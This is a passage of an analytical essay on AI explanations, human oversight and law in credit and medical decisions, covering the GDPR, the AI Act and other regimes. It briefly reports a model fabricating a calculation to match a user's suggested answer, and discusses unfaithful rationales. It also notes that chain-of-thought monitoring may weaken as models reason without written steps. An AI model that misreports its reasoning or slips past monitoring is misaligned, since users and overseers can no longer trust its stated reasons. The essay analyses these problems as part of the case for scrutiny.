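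One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked without written steps to solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better basic training and some changes in model design improve reasoning without written steps. It predicts that chains of thought will become a less reliable way to monitor models as they grow more capable.

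A model that can solve a problem only by writing out the steps must do much of its reasoning in the text. If it can reach the answer without them, the steps may have contributed little to it. Deciding on a £10,000 loan probably takes less working out than a 40-minute competition maths problem, so a loan officer has less reason than a mathematician to assume that the written steps produced the answer.

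### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers can check a model's stated reasons against its internal activity. To study how the model did the sum, Lindsey and colleagues built a copy of part of it in which many components correspond to recognisable ideas. They traced which components led to the answer, then suppressed or replaced the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether the output changed as predicted.

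The researchers used the same method on a medical case. The model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and it had to name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and wrote that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description never used that word, but the researchers found activity inside the model that corresponded to it. When they suppressed this activity, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would point to a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. In this case, the stated reason was at least part of the real one.

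The method can also expose a false reason. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not work out the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's answer to 0.8 (0.8 × 5 = 4) and presented that number as the result of a calculation.

Looking inside the model is more useful than changing the file when the cause is something the model inferred. If a model inferred from an applicant's purchases that she was pregnant and raised its estimate of her risk because of it, her file would have no "pregnant" entry for the bank to change.

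But researchers can't yet provide a full account of a decision like that one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic reports that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. A loan file with bank statements contains thousands of words. If researchers search for the influence of a postcode and find nothing, they may have missed it.

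Faster methods are narrower. A probe, for example, is a small program that learns to detect one particular thing from a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes probes by Mirtaheri and Belkin that predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a planted hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the whole chain of thought. But someone has to decide what a probe should look for, and a bank that never suspected its model of relying on postcodes would not build a probe to check for that.

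*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a model's internal activity in words at each step and uses the descriptions to detect where the model's reasoning becomes unfaithful. This could eventually give reviewers a useful warning. However, each description is itself an explanation produced by a second process, so it needs testing too.

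### What the reviewer can still check

Unfaithful explanations weaken the argument that reviewers need to see the model's reasons. If a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode but its written rationale cites her card debt, the officer may confirm that she owes £4,000 and approve the refusal without learning the model's real reason. The file will also record the debt as the reason, which makes the refusal look justified.

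This does little to help the case for review without explanations. Withholding an unfaithful rationale may prevent some false confidence, as the experiments on persuasive explanations suggest, but it doesn't tell the officer what the model relied on. If anything, unfaithful rationales make testing more important, because the bank can test whether postcodes affect the model's estimates without believing anything the model writes.

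An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if the officer treats it as a list of claims about the applicant. The schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 misdescribed how the model reached its answer, but it proved that the answer was 95. A loan rationale can't prove that a refusal is right, because nobody can show from a file that a person will fail to repay. The officer can check that the debts exist, and then has to decide whether they justify a refusal, just as if a colleague had written the rationale.

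## What is owed to the person the decision affects

If the bank employed a loan officer who corrected every wrong recommendation and accepted every right one, no explanation of the model could improve the officer's decisions. But the woman the bank refused would still have reasons to ask why.

A woman who has been refused a loan has to decide what to do next. If card debt put her over the lender's limit, she could spend a year paying it off. If the problem was her new job, she could wait and apply again. Without knowing the reason, she might do either one without improving her chances.

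She may also want to correct a mistake in her file or contest the bank's reasoning. Even if the officer caught every error, she couldn't know that. Officers miss many errors, so some applicants who suspect a mistake are right.

Kate Vredenburgh, Bram Vaassen and Seth Lazar each argue that institutions owe people explanations, but they disagree about who should receive them and what they should contain.

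### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses teachers in Washington, D.C., whom the city evaluated with a complex, proprietary model. Some lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could find nobody to tell them why. They had lost what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

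She holds that a right limits what powerful people may do. To justify a right, she has to show that it protects an important interest under threat, that nothing else would protect that interest as well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy is important enough when people cannot realistically avoid an institution. This is clearly true of courts and welfare offices, and it can be true of lenders in a society where people need credit to get on in life.

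Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that nothing else would do as well as an explanation. Several employers rejected Behm for low-skilled jobs he was qualified to do, and a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they could learn their score and still not know what the employer thought it measured or why that might be unfair.

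In the explanation Vredenburgh has in mind, the bank would state its rule and the reasons for it. For example, it would say that it counts card debt against applicants because people with more of it default more often. It would also tell applicants what generally helps people meet the rule. The explanation would not reconstruct how the model arrived at 14%.

General explanations like these can be enough to correct individual mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their income over the year. Suppose a casual worker earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. The system would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people in her position could show that their debts were wrong without any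 further explanation of their own cases.

Vredenburgh accepts that many people would struggle to use even a simple explanation, so she wants institutions to provide free experts, like the caseworkers in welfare offices who can tell people which form is missing and how to appeal. These experts would make the right to an explanation more useful but also more expensive, and she agrees that the right does not apply when little is at stake.

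Under this argument, a human reviewer is not enough if the person affected still gets no reasons. Vredenburgh's opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Officials arrest and execute him without ever telling him the charge, and people make every decision in the novel. Similarly, if a loan officer reviews a model's unexplained decision and gives no reasons either, the applicant is no better able to speak up for herself than if the model had decided alone.

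Some philosophers accept that self-advocacy matters but deny that it supports a general right to an explanation. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that people can use an explanation to advocate for themselves only if it is true and open to independent checking. They say these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. For instance, an editor choosing debut novels could commit to a checklist that authors can verify, but would probably choose worse books.

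This objection is much stronger for novels than for loans. A bank can state in advance that it wants borrowers who will repay, and readable models often predict repayment about as well as opaque ones. Cordasco and Véliz also think that institutions sometimes owe detailed explanations for three other reasons: legality, fairness and trust. So even if their conclusion is right, the bank may still have to explain a refusal.

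### Being able to plan

A person can need an explanation even when they have nothing to complain about. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects people for every government job. It is fair, and no team of people or other machines could choose better. The public trusts it, the government takes responsibility for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have their applications reconsidered without AI. But nobody knows how it weighs applicants' answers to its questionnaire.

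A student who hopes to work for the government therefore can't tell whether to aim for high grades or study abroad, or whether to give up her role in the student union for an extra maths course. She also can't weigh that career against the other things she wants. Vaassen argues that this undermines her autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life according to her own goals.

GOV-1 is a counterexample to the claim that oversight removes the need for explanations. The second review might correct a wrong rejection, but it comes years after the student chose her courses.

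The person affected needs only a fairly modest explanation. For Vaassen, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor alone would change the outcome or its probability. People can learn which factors do this without studying the model's inner workings. They also need only the patterns that hold across many cases. Knowing that a particular kind of social media name helps a few applicants by 0.02% would be useless to them.

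The smallest change may not help either, because what counts as small depends on the person. One applicant could pay off £3,000 of card debt more easily than she could find a job that pays £8,000 more, while another could do neither but could wait a year. Vaassen suggests offering a range of realistic options, though he leaves open whether this is practical.

The explanation has to be faithful, because people will act on it. If a bank tells an applicant she was refused because of card debt when the model relied on her postcode, she could pay off her cards without improving her chances. Unlike the bank, she can't test the model to find the real reason.

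Even a faithful explanation can go out of date. If the bank retrains its model in April, the advice it gave in January may no longer hold. The argument also weakens when people have alternatives. GOV-1 controls every government job, whereas a loan applicant may be able to try ten lenders with different models. Vredenburgh similarly argues that detailed advice about any one set of criteria matters less when lenders use several. But if all ten lenders buy their scores from the same agency, the applicant has as little choice as the student.

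### Answering to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar shifts attention from the applicant to everyone else, starting from the observation that AI lets a few people exercise power over many. One loan officer can treat a few hundred applicants badly, but the people who design a widely used credit model can affect millions.

Lazar argues that people with power must not only use it well but also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, which in a democracy comes from the public. Unless those people can explain how they decide, the public can't tell whether they meet these conditions. He imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 people at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. When one of them tells a resident to pick up some litter, the resident can't know that the order is genuine. Lazar concludes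 that the town has failed to give these people any authority.

On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules a system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike and who authorised it. Where publishing the details would help people cheat, the institution can explain itself to the public's representatives instead.

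A bank officer who reviews refusals cannot meet this demand, however good the reviews are, because the officer is part of the organisation whose power the public wants to check. The officer also sees one file at a time and might not notice a pattern across thousands.

Lazar also answers the comparison with medicines that nobody can explain. Doctors can test a drug in trials, patients generally have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. Those conditions are often missing when a bank assesses an applicant. If the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses some interest, but she has to go without the loan.

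The argument applies most clearly to public bodies, which act in citizens' names. Lazar thinks private companies must meet similar standards when they govern on the public's behalf, as when social media platforms enforce copyright law. He accepts that the same procedural standards may not apply to an ordinary bank, which merely has the public's permission to do business. His argument is therefore a much better reason for a benefits office to explain its system than for the bank to explain this one refusal.

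### Is it enough to explain the system?

If the public is the main audience, the bank might meet its obligations by explaining the system as a whole. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes a form of this transparency. Under such proposals, according to Buijsman, organisations would publish what a system is for, how they turned that goal into something a machine can calculate, and how well it performs. They would also report its biases and how well human oversight and appeals work.

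The bank could do this without opening up its model. It could publish the 10% limit, the kinds of data it uses, error rates for different groups of applicants, and its officers' catch rate and false override rate. This would be useful to regulators, journalists and campaigners. It would also help applicants plan, since they would know before applying that the bank considers card debt and time in a job.

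But a system can perform well in general and still treat one person wrongly. If a bank has recorded an applicant's £4,000 of card debt as £14,000, she can discover the mistake just by seeing her file. Buijsman argues that people can also object to a decision's reasoning while accepting all its facts. For example, the file might correctly record that she started her job four months ago, when she left a series of temporary contracts for a permanent post. If the model counted the move against her, she has a good objection, but she is unlikely to raise it unless someone tells her that the job mattered.

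*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) connects rights to an explanation with people's ability to contest decisions when courts use AI. A published error rate would be little help to a defendant who thinks the judge has misread her case.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that the most popular versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider those cases too rare and scattered to justify a right.

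That may be true of rights in general, but it is a weaker argument against giving reasons for an important refusal. Neither the bank nor the applicant can know in advance whether hers is one of the rare cases. If giving a short statement of reasons is only a small burden, the bank can give one to everybody it refuses, including the many people for whom it will change nothing. American credit law already requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, which Vredenburgh cites as evidence that the burden is tolerable.

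### How human involvement switches duties off in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats human involvement partly as an alternative to explanation. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A company can make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

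Other articles also require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. If a person genuinely makes the decision, the bank can therefore argue that it does not owe the applicant this information. She can still see her data and have errors corrected, but she loses the clearest legal basis for asking how the bank used the data.

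Vaassen complained in 2022 that even minimal human involvement might be enough to remove the duty. European data protection authorities had already rejected token involvement in their 2018 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

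The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the route further in *SCHUFA* in December 2023. After a lender refused a person credit, they asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated their score. The agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lender had made the decision and it had only supplied a number.

If the Court had agreed, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either the lender or the agency. The lender made the decision but didn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency knew but would not have counted as making a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. So if the score largely determines the result, the agency keeps its duties even when an officer makes the final decision.

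The judgment is less clear about a bank that builds its own model, because no second company is involved and no such gap arises. The applicant would probably have to show that the officer's review was not genuine, which is hard to do from outside the bank.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the same Court set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

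The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, such as telling the applicant that an income of £38,000 would have brought her below the limit. An unfaithful rationale would not satisfy the words "actually applied", however fluent it was.

A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This answers part of Vaassen's worry that secrecy would make the right useless in practice.

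The two judgments have made the GDPR's duties clearer and harder to avoid. But a company can still substitute human involvement for those duties, since Article 22 doesn't cover decisions that its staff really make. Under the UK's own version of the GDPR, amended in 2025, the test is now explicitly whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

### How the AI Act requires both

The EU's AI Act connects the safeguards differently, by making understanding the system part of overseeing it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly and override them (text reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

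Baum and Laux point out that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for someone who can correct the system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as calling for a person whose contribution is necessary for the decision. A bank could therefore let its model refuse applicants automatically and still comply with Article 14, if its staff could monitor the refusals and intervene effectively.

Human oversight does not remove the duty to explain. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. This right covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems on a list that includes credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it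 harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This addition was important because Vaassen had criticised the original proposal for requiring transparency towards the organisations that use AI but not towards the people they make decisions about.

It is unclear how much detail the new right provides. The bank might write that its model estimated a 14% risk, that its limit is 10%, and that an officer confirmed the refusal because of the applicant's debts and short time in her job. That would describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model arrived at 14%. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different for rights like this to work as people expect, and calls such rights reassuring but misleading.

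The oversight duty has a similar weakness. Langer and colleagues warn that a company could satisfy a checklist, for instance by telling officers about automation bias, without showing that the officers catch any errors. Testing them would provide better evidence but cost much more.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. McClune (2026) notes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies therefore have until December 2027 to put someone in the role.

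Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, with a general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems those are. A bank could therefore argue that applicants cannot rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

### One refusal under both laws

Suppose the woman had applied to a bank in Dublin for €10,000, and the bank uses its own model. Her rights under each law depend on how the bank reached its decision to refuse her.

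| How the bank refuses her | GDPR | AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends the refusal on its own | She can ask how the system used her data, ask for a person to intervene and contest the refusal | The bank must oversee the system, and she has a right to an explanation |
| An officer confirms it without a real check | The same, if she can show that the check was not genuine | The same, but the officer's click is not effective oversight |
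| An officer examines the file and decides | The special duties fall away, though she can still see and correct her data | The bank must oversee the system, and she has a right to an explanation |

Under these GDPR rules, the bank can owe her less explanation if it improves its human review. If it gives officers more time and real authority, it moves from the second row to the third. She is then less likely to be wrongly refused, but she has a weaker claim to know the reasons for a correct refusal. Oversight has replaced explanation in this case, but it doesn't meet her need to plan.

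Under the AI Act, the same improvement helps the bank comply with Article 14 but does not replace the right to an explanation under Article 86. That right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. In the first row, for example, the GDPR may already do so.

A loan applicant may not have to rely on either law. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person also takes part. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review. This fills much of the gap that the GDPR leaves for consumer loans, but the directive doesn't cover hiring decisions.

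### South Korea and California

South Korea's data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions, so human involvement can remove that right, much as in the GDPR. Its newer AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to arrange for human supervision and also to plan how to explain a system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically possible. High-impact AI can include systems for assessing loans.

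The AI Basic Act is written so that its safeguards apply together. But when the law took effect, Korean officials indicated that very few existing systems would count as high-impact, partly because people still make the final decision in most of them. If regulators keep to that view, having a human reviewer could remove a system from the high-impact category, and so from the duty to plan for explanations.

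California's rules on automated decision-making are closer to the GDPR. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. Businesses must notify people beforehand, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how the technology worked and how they used its output. Much of the data that banks hold falls under federal law instead, so the rules matter more for someone applying for a flat than for someone applying for a bank loan.

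The duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person is sufficiently involved. Under the rules, that person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must also analyse it together with any other relevant information and have the authority to change the result.

A property manager who sees "score 58, reject" and clicks a button would fail this test. A manager who knows what the score measures, reads the applicant's references and can approve the tenancy despite the score would pass. Under these rules, the company would then not have to explain the score to the applicant, but it would have to make sure that its own staff understood it.

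## Arranging the work so that a person can explain the final decision

Buijsman takes a position between the two camps. He argues that a person must be able to explain the final decision, but not necessarily the model, so an organisation may use an opaque system as long as the system's output is not itself the proposed decision. For example, a property manager who decides by reading an applicant's references can explain a rejection, even if nobody can explain the score that came with the file.

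### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Buijsman's opponents favor more accurate models because they think results are what count. He starts from the same premise, but a bank's results also depend on what its officers do with the model's output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They answered, saw the answer of an AI that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their minds. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

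Participants' reluctance to switch to the AI's answer can't be the whole explanation. If they began as accurate as the people without AI and switched in a random 28% of disagreements, they should have gained about 8.5 points (0.28 × 30.5). Either they switched in the wrong cases, or the AI was less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw.

Results also depend on how well an organisation corrects its mistakes. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The cause of that error is easy to guess, but with subtler errors developers may not know what to fix, so Buijsman expects explanations to improve results over time.

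Buijsman admits that feature scores and counterfactuals have mostly failed to improve people's decisions. He replies that people who saw them were no better at predicting the AI's outputs, so they hadn't come to understand it, and the experiments show little about what real understanding would do. This is fair, but only a few studies support him. In one, by Spatola (2024), people who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. Buijsman's argument that a model's accuracy is not enough is more convincing than his argument that explanations would make up the difference.

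He also thinks that nobody can yet properly explain the most complex systems. A strict explainability requirement would therefore keep them out of every high-stakes decision, so he proposes using them in a different role.

### Suggesting tests instead of a diagnosis

One example is a tool for sepsis, which can kill within hours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians whose hospital already had software that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The clinicians had learned to ignore it because alerts often came hours after treatment had begun, many were false, and the scores didn't indicate what to do next.

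The researchers then built SepsisLab, which recommends laboratory tests. Most results are missing when a patient arrives, so the system tries many plausible values for each one and measures how much its risk estimate varies. It ranks the tests by

value of a test = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty once the result is known

On past patients' records, the model scored 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.89 with about a tenth of the results, chosen this way, and 0.90 with all of them. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

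The doctor orders the tests, interprets them and makes the diagnosis. If a colleague asks why she gave antibiotics, she can point to the patient's lactate level and white blood cell count without mentioning the model.

Buijsman writes that the tool gives no direct recommendation on whether the patient has sepsis, but it shows a risk score for the present and the next four hours and colours high-risk patients red. Seeing red anchors a doctor in much the same way as seeing 14% anchors a loan officer. A version that showed only the tests would fit his argument better.

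Even that version would influence the diagnosis, because the model picks tests that reduce its own uncertainty about sepsis. If the patient has a blood clot in the lung, every result may be accurate and the diagnosis still wrong, because nobody ordered a scan. The doctor's reasons would be true but incomplete. One clinician responded to the recommendations, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". Still, an unnecessary blood test usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor can order other tests too.

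The evidence for SepsisLab itself is slight. The same six clinicians tried it on ten patients' records and liked it, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether it improved their diagnoses.

A bank could copy the idea by having its system prompt the officer to request the applicant's employment contract and latest card statements, without showing the 14%.

### Two independent readings

Breast screening provides much better evidence. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI read each scan without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the scan and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out what would have happened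 with different combinations of first readers.

| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, with 73 fewer recalls. The radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's verdict, so that verdict can't influence theirs. A fixed rule combines the verdicts, so nobody has to choose between their own answer and the AI's at this stage.

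In Buijsman's account, a flag from either reader sends the woman for further tests. In the trial, a flag led instead to a discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. They therefore had a simple post-hoc explanation when they made the decision that mattered to the patient.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a follow-up study in which radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Of the women they recalled, 22% in the first group and 3.4% in the second had cancer. That is about ten cancers for every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, and five for every 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist. The radiologists may have distrusted the AI, or it may have picked up signs that people find hard to see. When only the AI had flagged a woman, they also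 knew that two colleagues had found nothing, which they would not know if a hospital replaced one reader with the AI.

Independent reading also creates more disagreements to settle. In a simulation with 275,900 past cases, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that replacing one human reader with AI would cut human work by 30% to 45%, but raise the share of cases that needed arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%.

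A different arrangement has stronger evidence. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored scans from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

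*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. With AI, slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance.

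In MASAI, the AI highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The radiologists did not work independently of the AI, so good results don't always require the separation that Buijsman recommends. However, MASAI did not test whether separation would have produced better results.

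A larger British trial, EDITH, began in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will still read every scan, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

### Paying automatically and refusing by hand

Buijsman takes his third example, a health insurer, from a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues. An AI scores each claim. If the score is high enough, the insurer pays at once, and staff regularly check some of these payments. Otherwise the claim goes to an employee, who judges it without advice from the AI. The insurer presents these claims to employees as complicated cases that need human attention, and the employees approve many of them.

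The AI can therefore approve a claim but never reject one. Every rejection comes from a person who examined the claim and can explain what was wrong with it. Customers whose claims are approved rarely ask for reasons.

A bank could treat loans the same way. It would approve applicants below its 10% limit automatically and send the woman with the 14% estimate to an officer who sees her file but not the number. If the officer refuses her, the reasons she hears will be the officer's own. But the officer would know that she had not qualified for automatic approval, and might look for something wrong.

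The model can also cause unfair outcomes without rejecting anyone. Suppose it automatically pays 80% of claims from one district and 50% from another, and employees reject 20% of the claims that reach them. The first district ends up with 4% of its claims rejected and the second with 10%, even if the claims were equally good and the employees treated everyone alike. Each rejected customer would get a sensible reason, but none of the reasons would include the model's part in the gap, so the insurer has to compare outcomes across groups to find it.

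This arrangement also needs one outcome that hardly anyone will contest. Hiring has no such outcome when places are limited, because each automatic acceptance leaves one fewer job for the other applicants.

### Deciding first, or deciding only the doubtful cases

An organisation that wants its staff to see the AI's answer can make them record their own answer first, which gives them reasons that don't come from the machine. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' study deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, but deciding first did not improve accuracy overall in the heart-sound trial. The hotel-review experiment shows that people who decide first can easily fail to use good advice. Unlike in screening, where other people settle the disagreement, one person has to judge between the machine's answer and one they have already committed to.

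Another option is to send people only the cases the model is unsure about. Suppose a loan model gets 95% of 800 clear applications right and 70% of 200 doubtful ones. That is 900 correct decisions out of 1,000. If loan officers working without the model's advice get 80% of the doubtful ones right, the total rises to 920, and the officers read only a fifth of the files.

But nobody looks at the 40 mistakes among the clear cases. The pneumonia model could have been quite confident that patients with asthma were safe. If the bank counts only estimates between 8% and 12% as doubtful, the woman whose estimate is 14% gets an automatic refusal that no officer can explain. To meet Buijsman's condition, the bank has to refer every likely refusal to an officer, however confident the model is.

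Reviewers seem to prefer checking selectively. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. They also asked for more insight into how the AI reached its decisions, since people can't target weaknesses they don't know about. Selective checking therefore reduces the need to explain each output, but reviewers still need some understanding of the system.

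### Testing the reviewers

Where people check an AI's proposed decisions, the organisation can plant errors to see whether they notice. Airports do this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of luggage. Suppose a bank takes 1,000 files from a loan model that is right 99% of the time and adds 50 with recommendations the bank knows are wrong. If the loan officer catches 30 of the 50, the bank can estimate the officer's catch rate at 60%, give or take 14 percentage points, without waiting for loans to go bad.

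Planting errors also gives officers more reason to pay attention, because nearly 6% of the recommendations they see are now wrong. But officers may start overriding correct recommendations, so the bank should measure that too. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. For example, an officer is more likely to notice a false income figure than a model's hidden reliance on postcodes.

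An audit log can help show where a decision came from. It could record the officer's first answer, the AI's output, the documents the officer opened, and the final decision with its reasons. If an officer switches from "approve" to "refuse" seconds after seeing the 14% and then writes "card debt", the log is evidence that the number came before the reason. It can't prove what the officer was thinking, and an officer who opens a bank statement may not have read it.

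### Skill, lost accuracy and AI agents

Buijsman's proposal assumes that people stay good at the work they keep. He notes that doctors who use the sepsis tool still interpret the test results, but might forget how to choose the tests. Independent screening is safer in this respect, because radiologists keep reading scans unaided. At the insurer, new staff who see only difficult claims may never learn what an ordinary one looks like.

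Keeping the AI's answer from people also makes decisions less accurate when the AI is better than they are. Suppose the bank refers 300 applications, and the model would be right on 85% of them but unaided officers are right on 80%. The bank then makes 15 more wrong decisions by leaving them to the officers, but someone can explain its refusals. That might be reasonable for loans, but few patients would accept 15 more missed cases of sepsis.

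Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite the problems of reliance, nobody can object to it for its results. The remaining objections concern people's ability to plan and to contest decisions, and they matter more to a loan applicant than to an unconscious patient.

AI agents are harder to fit into his scheme because they act as well as advise. The insurer's arrangement suits them best. An agent could take harmless, reversible steps by itself, such as collecting an applicant's documents, and leave any refusal to an officer. But if the agent also summarises 90 pages of bank statements, its summary determines what the officer notices, much as the sepsis tool influences which results a doctor has.

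For technical work, the separation may defeat the purpose of using an agent, because a developer who had to judge a large change to a program without relying on the agent's account of it would have to redo much of the work. The developer could keep control of a few serious steps, such as deleting data or releasing the program to customers, and give reasons for those, but the agent would still have made the hundreds of smaller choices that led up to them.

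## What surveys of experts have asked and found

Buijsman's arrangements let an organisation use a model that nobody can explain, provided that people keep the decisions others may contest. Few experts have voted on whether good oversight makes explanations less necessary, but most of those who have say it does not. In 2025 the business journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) put this statement to a panel of 30 experts in AI strategy:

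"Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems."

According to the article that Data Privacy Brasil republished, 77% of the panel disagreed or strongly disagreed. That is 23 of the 30 panelists, and the other seven agreed, strongly agreed or were neutral. MIT Sloan Management Review reports its other panels in the same way. In its *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), for example, 85% of a panel of 20, or 17 people, agreed with the statement in the title.

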